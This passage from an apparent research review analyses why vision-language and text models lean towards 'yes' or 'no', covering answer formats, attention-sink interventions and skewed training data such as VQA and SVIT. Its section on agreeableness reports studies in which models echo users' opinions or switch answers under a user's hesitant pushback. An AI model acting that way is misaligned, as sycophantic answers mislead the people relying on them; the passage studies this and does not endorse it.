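For three of the four models, the answer format matters more than the meaning. Llama and GPT-4o lean slightly towards the affirmative statement when choosing between two options, but clearly towards "no" when they have to produce the word. Song and colleagues also kept the words but added letters, so that the model chose between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". This reduced the lean in most cases, but not for Mistral.

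A model's yes/no lean also depends on whether it knows the answer. Llama's lean was only 9.9 points on questions it could answer, compared with 63.8 on those where it lacked the knowledge. Song and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which "no" stands in for "I don't know". Their test with an explicit "Unanswerable" option supports that reading. Where Qwen lacked the knowledge, 94% of its "no" answers switched to "Unanswerable", but less than half of its "yes" answers did. With this option, however, Qwen also gave up 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions it did know.

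Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the lean, and it increased the lean for Mistral and GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o first answered correctly that the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned step by step, it named the author, noted that no widely available information confirmed his attendance, and changed its answer to "no". Qwen's negative bias score rose with reasoning mainly because its answers in the two-option format became more neutral, while its yes/no lean hardly changed.

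A text model that lacks evidence tends to answer "no", while LLaVA-1.5 without an image tends to answer "yes". This counts somewhat against the view that LLaVA-1.5 inherited its yes-bias from its language model. But on PubMedQA, which asks biomedical research questions such as whether a protein influences cancer survival, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o all leaned towards "yes" when they lacked the knowledge, Mistral by 65 points.

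In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. He asked five models questions about legal texts, worded either as a neutral choice between A and B or as a yes/no question. In English, the models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose B, the equivalent neutral option. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. He concluded that in English the models prefer "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

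His own English counts, however, suggest that most of the models lean towards the word "yes". He asked both "Do you agree that …?" and "Do you disagree that …?" about the same items, so a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of each pair, or 50% of the time. Across both questions, four of the five models said "yes" between 60% and 65% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Some of the four may have misread "disagree". The increase in "no" answers to the plain questions may be partly due to the neutral version, in which the models may have favoured option A because it always came first.

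Text models do not seem to share a bias towards either "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that the bias took a different form in each of the ten frontier models it tested.

### Agreeableness

Another version of the view is that the yes-bias comes from sycophancy. A model might treat the question "Is there a couch?" as a hint that there is a couch, even though the question states no opinion.

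*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open text models after each stage of training. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training, the stage usually blamed, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. That stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. On a test of echoing the user's opinion, models that had only been pretrained already agreed 71% to 72% of the time. Developers who add an image encoder to a model like these therefore start with one that already tends to agree, which would fit the view that the language model brings the yes-bias.

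It is less clear that this agreeableness produces yes-bias. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreeableness from expectations learned in pretraining. One condition paired an unusual image, such as an object in the wrong colour, with a neutral question. Another paired an ordinary image with a prompt that made a false claim about it. A third paired an unusual image with a false prompt that matched common expectations.

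On multiple-choice questions, six of the twelve models did worse with the misleading prompt than with the unusual image, five did better and one scored the same. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92% with the unusual image and 79% with the misleading prompt, while GPT-5.1 scored 77% and 83%. Ten of the twelve did worse with both combined than with the unusual image alone. The misleading-prompt and unusual-image conditions used different images, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure which influence is stronger. The test also contains no plain yes/no questions, and a false assertion puts far more pressure on a model than POPE's wording does.

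In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) added a user's hesitant opinion to yes/no questions from MME, then compared models' answers about an image with their answers about a text description that contained the necessary fact. GPT-4o changed its answer 12.4% of the time with images and 7.5% with text. InternVL2-8B changed its answer 19.4% of the time with images and 13.5% with text. Models changed their answers more often when the image resolution was lowered.

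The researchers attribute this to low confidence in images, since multimodal training is short compared with training on text. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, explain that a model changes its answer when the pressure exceeds its initial preference for the truth. A higher rate of changed answers can therefore mean that this preference is weaker, without the model being any more inclined to please the user. A description that states the answer is stronger evidence than a picture, and this difference could account for the whole gap. An agreeable model also follows the user towards "no" as readily as towards "yes".

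*To See or To Please* (2026) uses the term "visual sycophancy" more broadly. In 72.9% of 9,000 cases across nine vision-language models, the model's internal state still contained the visual evidence, but its answer contradicted that evidence. This suggests that many errors arise after perception, but a strong learned preference for one answer could produce the same pattern even in a model with no tendency to agree.

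### What the view explains and what it must add

Language models bring expectations about the world. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five vision-language models and found that they made more errors when the text alone strongly suggested a particular completion, even when the image offered good evidence. Such expectations can explain why a model that sees a mouse also reports a keyboard that isn't there, but they explain less well why it would favour "yes" for objects that nothing in the picture suggests.

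The view could also explain why MiniGPT-4 leaned heavily towards "yes" although its instruction tuning contained no yes/no questions about images. The Qwen results are harder to explain. Qwen2.5-7B had the strongest lean towards "no" in the tests by Song and colleagues, yet Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba built on the Qwen2.5 language models, answered "yes" 15 points too often in the video comparison by Huang, Chen and colleagues. The two sets of questions were very different, so this isn't a controlled test, but Qwen2.5-VL can't simply have inherited a general tendency to answer "yes" from Qwen2.5.

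Something about pictures must therefore reverse the language model's bias toward "no". Multimodal training could do this, which would make imbalanced image questions part of the cause again. The model could also give the image too little weight. A third possibility is that the language model learned from text to expect "yes" to questions about a picture's contents, because people usually ask about things that are there, while expecting "no" to obscure factual questions. The PubMedQA results suggest that text models can have such separate expectations. If the third explanation is right, the original Vicuna should say "yes" to most of POPE's questions.

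## The view that it arises from how the model weighs its inputs

The third explanation is that a yes-biased model weighs the parts of its input wrongly. The picture may contain enough evidence for a "no", and the encoder may pass that evidence on, but the evidence then has too little influence on the answer. Chan, Suresh and colleagues make the most detailed case for this in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, where they trace the bias to the model's attention to uninformative text at the start of its input.

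### Attention and attention sinks

Each layer of a language model updates the vector for each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query vector q for the token it is updating, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token it can draw on. The weight that token i gives to token j is

A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The weights in a head always sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

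In LLaVA-1.5, the input begins with system tokens, which are a start-of-text marker and a fixed message about how the model should behave. The 576 image tokens come next, followed by the user's question. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how the 7-billion-parameter version distributes its attention when answering. After the second layer, the system tokens received 85% of the attention. The average system token received 472 times as much as the average image token.

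Text-only models do something similar. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that attracts a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B. They argue that sinks are useful because they let an attention head leave the other tokens' vectors nearly unchanged when it has nothing to add. In a head they examined, the first token had a very small value vector, so attention to it added almost nothing to the result. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found unusually small value vectors for the first token.

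A large share of attention on the system tokens therefore doesn't show that a model is underusing the image. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) found a similar pattern whether the model received a real picture, pure noise or no picture at all. Researchers have to change the attention pattern to find out whether it affects the answers.

### Moving attention away from the system tokens

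Chan and colleagues did this in the last eight of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 25 to 32. They first added up the attention weights on the system tokens, the image and the question. They then set the system's total, αₛ, to zero and divided it between the other two in proportion to what each already had:

αᵣ′ = αᵣ + αₛ · αᵣ / (α for image + α for question)

If the system tokens have 80% of the attention, the image 4% and the question 16%, the change raises the image's share to 20% and the question's to 80%. Because the three original shares sum to 1, the formula simplifies to αᵣ / (1 − αₛ), which multiplies both remaining shares by the same factor, here 5. The image and question therefore contribute more to the result, while the balance between them stays the same.

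They tried this on six tests made of matched yes/no pairs. BEAF uses questions about objects edited out of photographs. HallusionBench covers charts, optical illusions and reasoning. MME mostly tests knowledge, such as the name of a landmark or the country a film came from. NaturalBench pairs one caption with two similar images, while SugarCrepe pairs one image with two similar captions. Winoground uses captions that contain the same words in a different order. They later added the three splits of POPE.

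The table gives results before and after the change. Discriminability and the criterion are calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates.

| Test | Correct share of "yes" | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
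| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.61 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| POPE, random | 50% | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
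| POPE, popular | 50% | 52.1% → 42.9% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| POPE, adversarial | 50% | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |

The yes-rate fell on every test. Accuracy rose on five of the original six tests and on POPE's adversarial split. Paired accuracy on Winoground rose from 7.4% to 19.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Removing the system attention without redistributing it barely changed the yes-rate, which went from 89.8% to 89.3% on HallusionBench and from 95.4% to 94.8% on Winoground. Chan and colleagues conclude that yes-bias has two causes, excess system attention and the resulting shortage of attention to the image and the question. Work on attention sinks suggests a simpler explanation. If the system tokens' value vectors are close to zero, removing attention to them changes little, and the whole effect of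 redistribution comes from multiplying the contributions of the image and the question. This explanation is uncertain because the value vectors were measured in text-only models, and mostly for the first token.

The effect also depends on which layers are changed. The same change in the first 16 layers consistently reduced accuracy, and in layers 17 to 24 it gave no consistent gain. Liu, Deng and Zach's correction, which mostly skips the last layer, also reduced yes-rates by intervening late in the model.

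### A push towards "no"

The intervention mainly shifts the criterion (last two columns of the table). The criterion rises on all nine tests, by between 0.4 and 1.1, while d′ rises slightly on five tests and falls on four. The model therefore becomes more likely to answer "no" whether or not it was already yes-biased. Accuracy improves on tests where the model had a strong yes-bias and falls on the others.

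This is clearest in the results for the three POPE splits, where the criterion rises by about half a unit on each. The rise helps on the adversarial split, where the model had leaned towards "yes", but pushes the model too far towards "no" on the other two. Some of the adversarial gain comes from better discrimination, since a neutral criterion alone would have given the original model only 83.4%, and the model reached 85.1% after the change.

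The intervention can achieve little when the model can hardly tell whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", as on HallusionBench. The changed model answers 53.3% of the questions there correctly, less than the 57.8% that a program would get by always answering "no".

### The coarse-match explanation

Chan and colleagues have another explanation for why some tests improve and others don't. They propose that attention to the system tokens encourages the model to rely on a coarse summary of its input. A coarse summary is enough for the kind of question in MME, such as telling a stable from a junkyard, but not for rejecting the SugarCrepe caption "Two striped-and-spotted zebras are battling each other on hind legs" when the zebras in the picture have only stripes. Nearly everything in that caption fits the picture, so a model relying on a coarse summary accepts it.

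The proposed default to "yes" applies when the coarse summary doesn't settle a question. A coarse match can produce a wrong "yes" even without this default, because a nearly true caption resembles the picture. The default therefore needs a separate explanation, which could be the training data. Training also shapes the attention patterns, so the coarse match may partly result from the data too.

For direct evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between image and text representations in the late layers. Cosine similarity is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. They thought system attention blends the two kinds of input, so they expected redistributing it to lower the similarity. Similarity fell on all seven datasets, for example from 0.137 to 0.090 on Winoground and from 0.135 to 0.092 on NaturalBench.

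But similarity fell just as much on MME, from 0.136 to 0.090, where accuracy went down. Before the intervention, similarity was nearly the same on every dataset, between 0.127 and 0.139, although the yes-rates ranged from 42% to 95%. HallusionBench had the lowest similarity and a yes-rate of 90%. Similarity therefore changes with the intervention but does not vary with the bias across datasets. The paper doesn't report similarity for plain removal, which would show whether it can fall while the yes-rate stays the same.

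Another problem with the account is that Chan and colleagues support their claim that sinks blend information by citing Barbero and colleagues, who found nearly the opposite. When Barbero and colleagues removed the first token from prompts to the text model Gemma 7B, changing one word affected the other tokens' representations much more. They conclude that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens.

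d′ fell on NaturalBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground, which depend on detail. It should have risen most on these tests if the intervention had given the model access to finer detail. The original model's d′ is a rough estimate on SugarCrepe and Winoground, because the model missed very few true captions, but there is no sign of an improvement.

NaturalBench also contains questions with the options A and B, which serve as a control. The intervention raised accuracy on these from 68.9% to 69.3% and paired accuracy from 39.5% to 41.5%. Paired accuracy on the yes/no questions rose more, from 21.6% to 34.6%. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that their mechanism is specific to yes-bias. They seem to be right, but the result also counts against the coarse-match explanation, since better access to detail should help with both kinds of question, while a shift in the threshold for "yes" would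 help only with the yes/no questions.

In one example that supports this, they showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal, and why. The original model's answer began with "yes" and the changed model's with "no", but both answers then described strawberries as an unusual topping. The original model already had the relevant information, but the first word of its answer didn't reflect it.

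### Too little attention to the image

The more common version of the input-weighing view is that models attend too little to the image. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) gave an early statement of this view in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They found that when a model's caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, the model often mentioned the same object again when given only the caption up to that point, without the image. They called this "text inertia" and attributed it to the model neglecting the image tokens.

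Their correction raises the attention scores of image tokens before the exponential in the attention formula, so that for LLaVA a score a becomes a + 0.5|a|. It also penalises words the model would have predicted without the picture. The correction cut the share of LLaVA's captions that mention an object not in the picture from 46.6% to 24.8%, but raised accuracy on single POPE questions only from 84.8% to 85.8%. They suggested that image neglect may be less noticeable when the answer is just "yes" or "no".

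Chan and colleagues applied this correction to their own tests and found no reduction in yes-bias. The yes-rate rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on HallusionBench and from 57.9% to 58.9% on POPE's adversarial split. Doubling the image attention in selected heads lowered the rates a little, to 88.2% and 54.5%.

This comparison favours the paper's own method because the interventions differ in strength. Removing all the system attention releases most of the attention in the model, while the boosts to the image are much smaller. Moving all the released attention to the image lowered the yes-rate on HallusionBench to 65.8%. Moving the question's attention to the image lowered it only to 83.4%, but there was probably much less of it to move. Enough extra image attention can evidently reduce yes-bias.

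Moving the system attention to the question generally worked even better than moving it to the image, and the comparison is fair because the same amount was moved. The yes-rate on HallusionBench fell to 39.1%, slightly below the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Accuracy was higher when attention went to the question than to the image on NaturalBench (67.5% against 65.6%) and SugarCrepe (65.0% against 62.5%), but lower on MME (61.3% against 66.4%). All of these results would follow if attention to the question pushed the model harder towards "no".

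Attending more to the question can help a model answer a question about a picture because, by the late layers, the question tokens have absorbed information from the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that in LLaVA-1.5 these tokens act as global descriptors of the picture, so a model can get visual information from them without attending to the image tokens. When Chan and colleagues shifted attention in the last eight layers from the image to the question, accuracy on HallusionBench hardly changed, going from 45.6% to 45.5%. By their definitions, image attention in these layers is both redundant, since removing it does no harm, and insufficient, since adding to it helps. They acknowledge that they did not expect it to be redundant.

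Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, reported findings that are hard to reconcile with this. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat attended mostly to the image when they invented objects in captions, but mostly to the text when they gave wrong yes/no answers. This suggests that more attention to the question should make yes-bias worse. However, the measurements are correlational, and they group wrong "yes" answers with wrong "no" answers. Neglecting the image would make both more common, so it explains a lean towards "yes" only if the model already favours that answer when it lacks evidence.

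A model that attends more to the image may still not attend to the right part of it. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that attention kept settling on the same regions of a picture when the questions were about different objects in it. Boosting all image attention in proportion would also strengthen this pattern.

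### Other internal accounts

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, look for the cause in the key vectors. A query gives more weight to keys that point in a similar direction. They argue that queries match text keys better than image keys because queries are shaped mainly by training on text. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5, the distance between image and text keys was 0.94, where 0 means identical distributions, compared with 0.01 between two sets of image keys and 0.02 between two sets of text keys. The distance between image and text keys was 0.76 in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, so the difference isn't confined to old models.

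They then fine-tuned three models with an added penalty on this distance. The gap narrowed, attention to the image increased in most layers, and on every benchmark tested the models did at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. But they don't report yes-rates, so their results support the general idea that models underuse images but don't explain why the errors would be "yes".

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) measured how often models agreed with plainly false statements about pictures, such as that a couch was above a teddy bear. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "TRUE" to 78% of them and Qwen-VL-Chat to 75%. When Thube reversed a relation, for example by changing "left" to "right", LLaVA changed its answer only 1.2% of the time. Because the models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", the result suggests that LLaVA's tendency to agree isn't limited to the word "yes".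 It is also hard to explain by coarse matching alone, since some of the statements were absurd.

Thube used activation patching to locate the fault, which involves recording the model's internal activations while it correctly rejects a false statement, then copying some of them into a run where it wrongly accepts another false statement about the same image. The copied activations corrected the answer in about 23% of trials, most often when they came from attention layers. Thube concludes that the model fails to integrate text and vision. But activations from a run that ended in "FALSE" may just encode that answer, in which case the correction is weak evidence about perception.

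Thube places the strongest effects in "mid-to-late" layers, though the paper singles out layers 7 and 8, which would be early in LLaVA's 32. The paper attributes the bias to instruction tuning that rewards agreeableness, but doesn't compare models with and without such tuning.

### Other models

Chan and colleagues repeated their intervention on three more models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has better training data and processes images at higher resolution, was still strongly yes-biased, and the intervention affected it much as it had LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its yes-rate fell from 87.2% to 61.5% on HallusionBench and from 91.3% to 76.8% on Winoground. But its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, which is worse than guessing. A shift in the criterion can't push accuracy below guessing if the model has any ability to tell the cases apart, so the intervention must have disrupted something else.

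In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same change slightly reduced the yes-rate on HallusionBench and SugarCrepe but raised it on three other tests, including from 74.4% to 79.3% on Winoground. Accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 50.9% to 61.3% when all the system attention went to the image and to 61.0% when it all went to the question, but only to 51.3% when the two shared it. If the image and the question had both been getting too little attention, splitting it between them should have worked about as well as giving it all to either one.

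Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy never rose by more than 0.5%, and it fell slightly on MME. Chan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL allocates attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and language model together. They report only accuracy for this model, which can hide a change in the criterion. However, the masked-laptop study found a clear yes-bias in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, so the kind of system attention found in LLaVA may not be necessary for the bias.

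### What a fixed training ratio can explain

LLaVA-1.5-7B has a yes-rate of 42% on MME and 95% on Winoground, with the same weights and training data. If a skewed training ratio causes yes-bias, the log-odds formula predicts different yes-rates on different tests, because a given ratio has more effect when d′ is low. The gap between the two tests is therefore not strong evidence by itself against a skewed ratio as the cause. The table shows the yes-rate the formula predicts for a ratio of two "yes" answers to each "no", using the model's d′ on each test, and the ratio that would fit the observed rate.

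| Test | Predicted yes-rate at a ratio of 2 | Observed yes-rate | Ratio that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 62% | 42% | 0.6 |
| POPE, random | 55% | 50% | 1.0 |
| POPE, popular | 56% | 52% | 1.3 |
| HallusionBench | over 99% | 90% | 1.3 |
| BEAF | 46% | 45% | 1.8 |
| POPE, adversarial | 59% | 58% | 1.9 |
| NaturalBench | 72% | 86% | 3.6 |
| Winoground | 78% | 95% | 4.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 62% | 92% | 18 |

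A single mild ratio, between 1 and 2, roughly fits the results on POPE and BEAF. It also accounts for HallusionBench, where the model can barely tell true from false, so a ratio of only 1.3 is enough to produce a yes-rate of 90%, which looks like a severe bias.

The three tests at the bottom need a further explanation. All of them use false statements that are nearly true of the image, so a coarse match could account for the extra "yes" answers. Neither a surplus of "yes" answers in training nor a coarse match would make the model lean towards "no", as it does on MME. It could explain the MME result if the model had learned separate frequencies of "yes" and "no" for different kinds of question.

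The training ratio alone does not easily explain the 13-billion-parameter model's answers. This model has the same training data as the 7-billion-parameter model, but its yes-rate on Winoground is 74%, compared with 95% for the smaller model. With the same training ratio, it should say "yes" more often, because its d′ on that benchmark is, if anything, lower (0.63 against 0.84). The ratio that fits its answers is about 1.5 on Winoground and about 4 on SugarCrepe, compared with 4.6 and 18 for the smaller model. Models trained on the same data can evidently differ greatly in how often they say "yes", so how each model uses what it learned must also affect its yes-rate.

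## Are the training sets in fact skewed towards yes?

At least one training set is heavily skewed towards "yes", but very few counts are available. The only one found so far for an instruction-tuning set is in *SVIT*. *SVIT* used GPT-4 to write 4.2 million questions, answers and descriptions about photographs, and then drew a random sample of 80,000. Yes/no questions made up 7.5% of the sample, or 6,000 items, with 20 "yes" answers for each "no". That is about 5,700 "yes" answers and 290 "no" answers, so a model trained on it would see "no" as the right answer about once in every 280 items in the sample.

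The sample contained equal numbers of conversations, reasoning questions, questions about marked regions and detailed descriptions. Detailed descriptions make up less than 3% of the full set, so the full set may have a different share of yes/no questions.

The skew probably comes from GPT-4's input. The version used could not see images and instead received captions and human annotations, with an average of 21 named objects per image. Such a list supports many questions with the answer "yes" but few with the answer "no", since an object missing from the list may still be in the image.

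LLaVA-Instruct, a set of 158,000 items used to train the original LLaVA, has a similar origin. GPT-4 wrote it from five captions and a few object locations per image. It may well have a similar skew, but there is no known count of its yes/no answers. There is also no known count for the mixture of about 665,000 items used to train LLaVA-1.5, for the question set GQA, or for the open training sets of 2025 and 2026. Outsiders have no count for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini and lack the data to make one, so the premise is untested for these models.

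*DEPICT* (2026), a method for judging whether a generated image matches its caption, provides indirect evidence about questions generated from captions. On four ordinary benchmarks, the captions implied the answer "no" to 0.1% to 4.0% of the questions, or at least 24 "yes" answers for each "no". On a fifth benchmark, which includes many negated captions, the share of "no" answers was 34.7%. Within that benchmark, it was 0.4% for affirmative captions and 86.8% for captions that only said what was missing. The balance of answers evidently depends on whether the captions are affirmative. But these questions are meant to check a caption's content, so they are probably more one-sided than questions in a conversation about a picture.

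### Questions written by people

The skew predates instruction tuning. For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Paid workers looked at each photograph and tried to think of a question that would stump a "smart robot". About 38% of the questions were yes/no, and 58.8% of their answers were "yes", a yes-to-no ratio of 1.4. *Visual Dialog* (2016) puts the share in the same dataset at 61.4%, a ratio of 1.6.

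These ratios are mild, but some questions have much larger ones. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes", a yes-to-no ratio of 49. For "Is the man standing", 69% of the answers were "no", a ratio of 0.45. A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

Always answering "yes" scored 70.8% on the yes/no questions in the original test, although only 58.8% of the answers were "yes". The score is higher because ten people answered each question, and the scoring gives full credit for any answer that at least three of them gave.

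People rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless they can see one, but they also ask about things that are noticeably missing. In a clipart version of the dataset, the answer to nearly all questions beginning "Are there leaves on" was "no". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Yin and Yang* that people tend to ask this only when a tree is bare.

*Visual Dialog* offers a useful comparison, because its questioners could not see the picture. Only 47.0% of its yes/no answers were "yes".

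Software can generate questions with any ratio of "yes" to "no" answers. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) used equal numbers of each for its questions about whether an object is present. In *RSVQA* (2020), which covers satellite and aerial images, "yes" and "no" were almost equally common in the low-resolution set, while "no" was the most common answer in the high-resolution set. *DCQA* (2023), a set of questions about charts, had more "no" than "yes" answers until its developers corrected the imbalance.

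| Dataset | Source of the questions | Share of yes/no answers that are "yes" | Y:N |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SVIT*, random sample | GPT-4, from annotations | 95.2% | 20 |
| *VQA*, photographs | People who saw the image | 58.8% | 1.4 |
| *VQA*, clipart | People who saw the image | 55.9% | 1.3 |
| *RSVQA*, low resolution | Software | 50.4% | 1.0 |
| *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, object presence | Software | 50.0% | 1.0 |
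| *Visual Dialog* | People who did not see the image | 47.0% | 0.9 |
| *DCQA*, before correction | Software | 35.2% | 0.5 |

### What balancing did to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues were the first to try to remove the skew. They used the clipart scenes because people could edit them. Workers flipped the answer to each question by changing its scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could move the sun into open sky. The researchers then trained models on either the original scenes or a balanced set of about the same size. The table shows accuracy after training on the original scenes, followed by accuracy after training on the balanced set.

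| Test | Model that sees the scene | Model that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 79.2% → 72.8% | 78.9% → 60.8% |
| Balanced questions | 68.1% → 74.7% | 66.0% → 63.3% |
| Both scenes in a pair correct | 9.8% → 34.7% | 0% → 0% |

With the original data, the model that sees the scene was barely more accurate than the model that sees only the question. Balanced training made the model that sees the scene less accurate on the original questions and more accurate on the balanced ones, as the log-odds formula would predict. It made the model that sees only the question less accurate on both.

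On pairs, random guessing would get both scenes right 25% of the time, so a score of 9.8% means that the model usually gave the same answer to both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that balanced training forced the model to extract visual information. However, paired accuracy would also rise if the model simply stopped answering from the wording of the question, without any improvement in perception.

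Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs. Workers could not easily edit these, so they chose from 24 similar photographs one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They could not find one for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the answer was the same for the new photograph as for the old one. The resulting dataset, VQA-v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of images and questions.

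They balanced "yes" and "no" answers for each question, because with only the overall totals equal, a model could still have learned to answer "yes" to questions about clocks and "no" to questions about standing men.

After training on the original data, the model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge scored 81.2% on the original yes/no questions but only 70.4% on the balanced ones. Training on a balanced set of the original size raised its score on the balanced questions to 74.9%, and training on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised it to 77.4%. The first gain, of 4.5 points, is the better measure of balancing's effect, because the further gain came with more data. Even the first gain may not come only from the changed ratio of yes to no answers, since the balanced set also taught the model to compare similar photographs.

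"Yes" was still the most common answer in VQA-v2. Always answering "yes" scored 61.2% on yes/no questions, while a model that saw only the question scored 67.0%, so the wording of a question still gave some clue to its answer. Goyal and colleagues do not give the exact share of "yes" answers, and the 61.2% cannot be used as that share because of the lenient scoring.

### Why captions rarely say "no"

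Most of the text in early multimodal training is captions, which contain no yes/no answers but are nearly all affirmative. Someone captioning a photograph of a kitchen has no reason to mention a missing object unless a reader would expect to find it there. *Not Just What's There* (2026), citing Park and colleagues, reports that no more than 0.7% of pretraining captions contain negation.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) studied what this does to contrastive models such as CLIP. These models have one encoder for images and another for text. They learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but do not generate answers. The researchers' benchmark, NegBench, contains 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images.

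In one task, a model finds pictures that fit a description such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it chooses among four captions, which may say that something is present, absent, or both. In the first task, the original CLIP had the right photograph among its top five results 54.8% of the time with ordinary captions and 48.0% with negated ones. On the multiple-choice questions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did no better. On one set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative.

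The researchers then used a language model to add mentions of absent objects to captions from a collection of about 10 million images, and an object detector to check that the objects were absent. They fine-tuned CLIP on the edited captions, with the original captions as a control.

| CLIP fine-tuned on | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
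| Nothing further | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and multiple-choice items | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Most of the improvement in retrieval with negated captions also appeared in the control, so the negated captions account for only about 3 points of it. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence that a shortage of negation in training matters, because accuracy fell with the original captions and rose with the negated ones. The highest score came from training on questions in the same four-option format as the test, so some of that gain may reflect practice with the format.

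The "affirmation bias" described by Alhamoud and colleagues is a different error from yes-bias, despite the similar name. The models they tested often chose captions that wrongly denied something visible, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, because they matched the word "dog" and ignored the "not". A yes-biased model reports that a missing object is present. LLaVA also uses only CLIP's image encoder, not its text encoder, so it cannot directly inherit CLIP's confusion of "a dog" with "no dog".

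Models that generate answers also struggle with negation. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B and CogVLM2 often gave inconsistent or random answers to questions such as "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. Random answers do not show a bias towards "yes".

### Balanced questions, biased models

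Models trained on VQA-v2 still say "yes" too often, which is a difficulty for the premise. According to *SVIT*, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and mPLUG-Owl2 were trained partly on images from both VQA-v2 and GQA. Yet LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions in SugarCrepe and Winoground, mPLUG-Owl2 had yes-rates of up to 83% on POPE, and Qwen-VL-Chat accepted three-quarters of plainly false statements.

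Other data may outweigh the balanced questions. If LLaVA-Instruct had the same proportions as the *SVIT* sample, it would contribute about 11,300 "yes" answers and 560 "no" answers to the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. If the rest of the mixture held 50,000 evenly split yes/no questions, an assumption made only for illustration, the overall yes-to-no ratio would be about 1.4. That would be enough to explain the mild bias on POPE's popular split, but not the yes-rates on SugarCrepe and Winoground.

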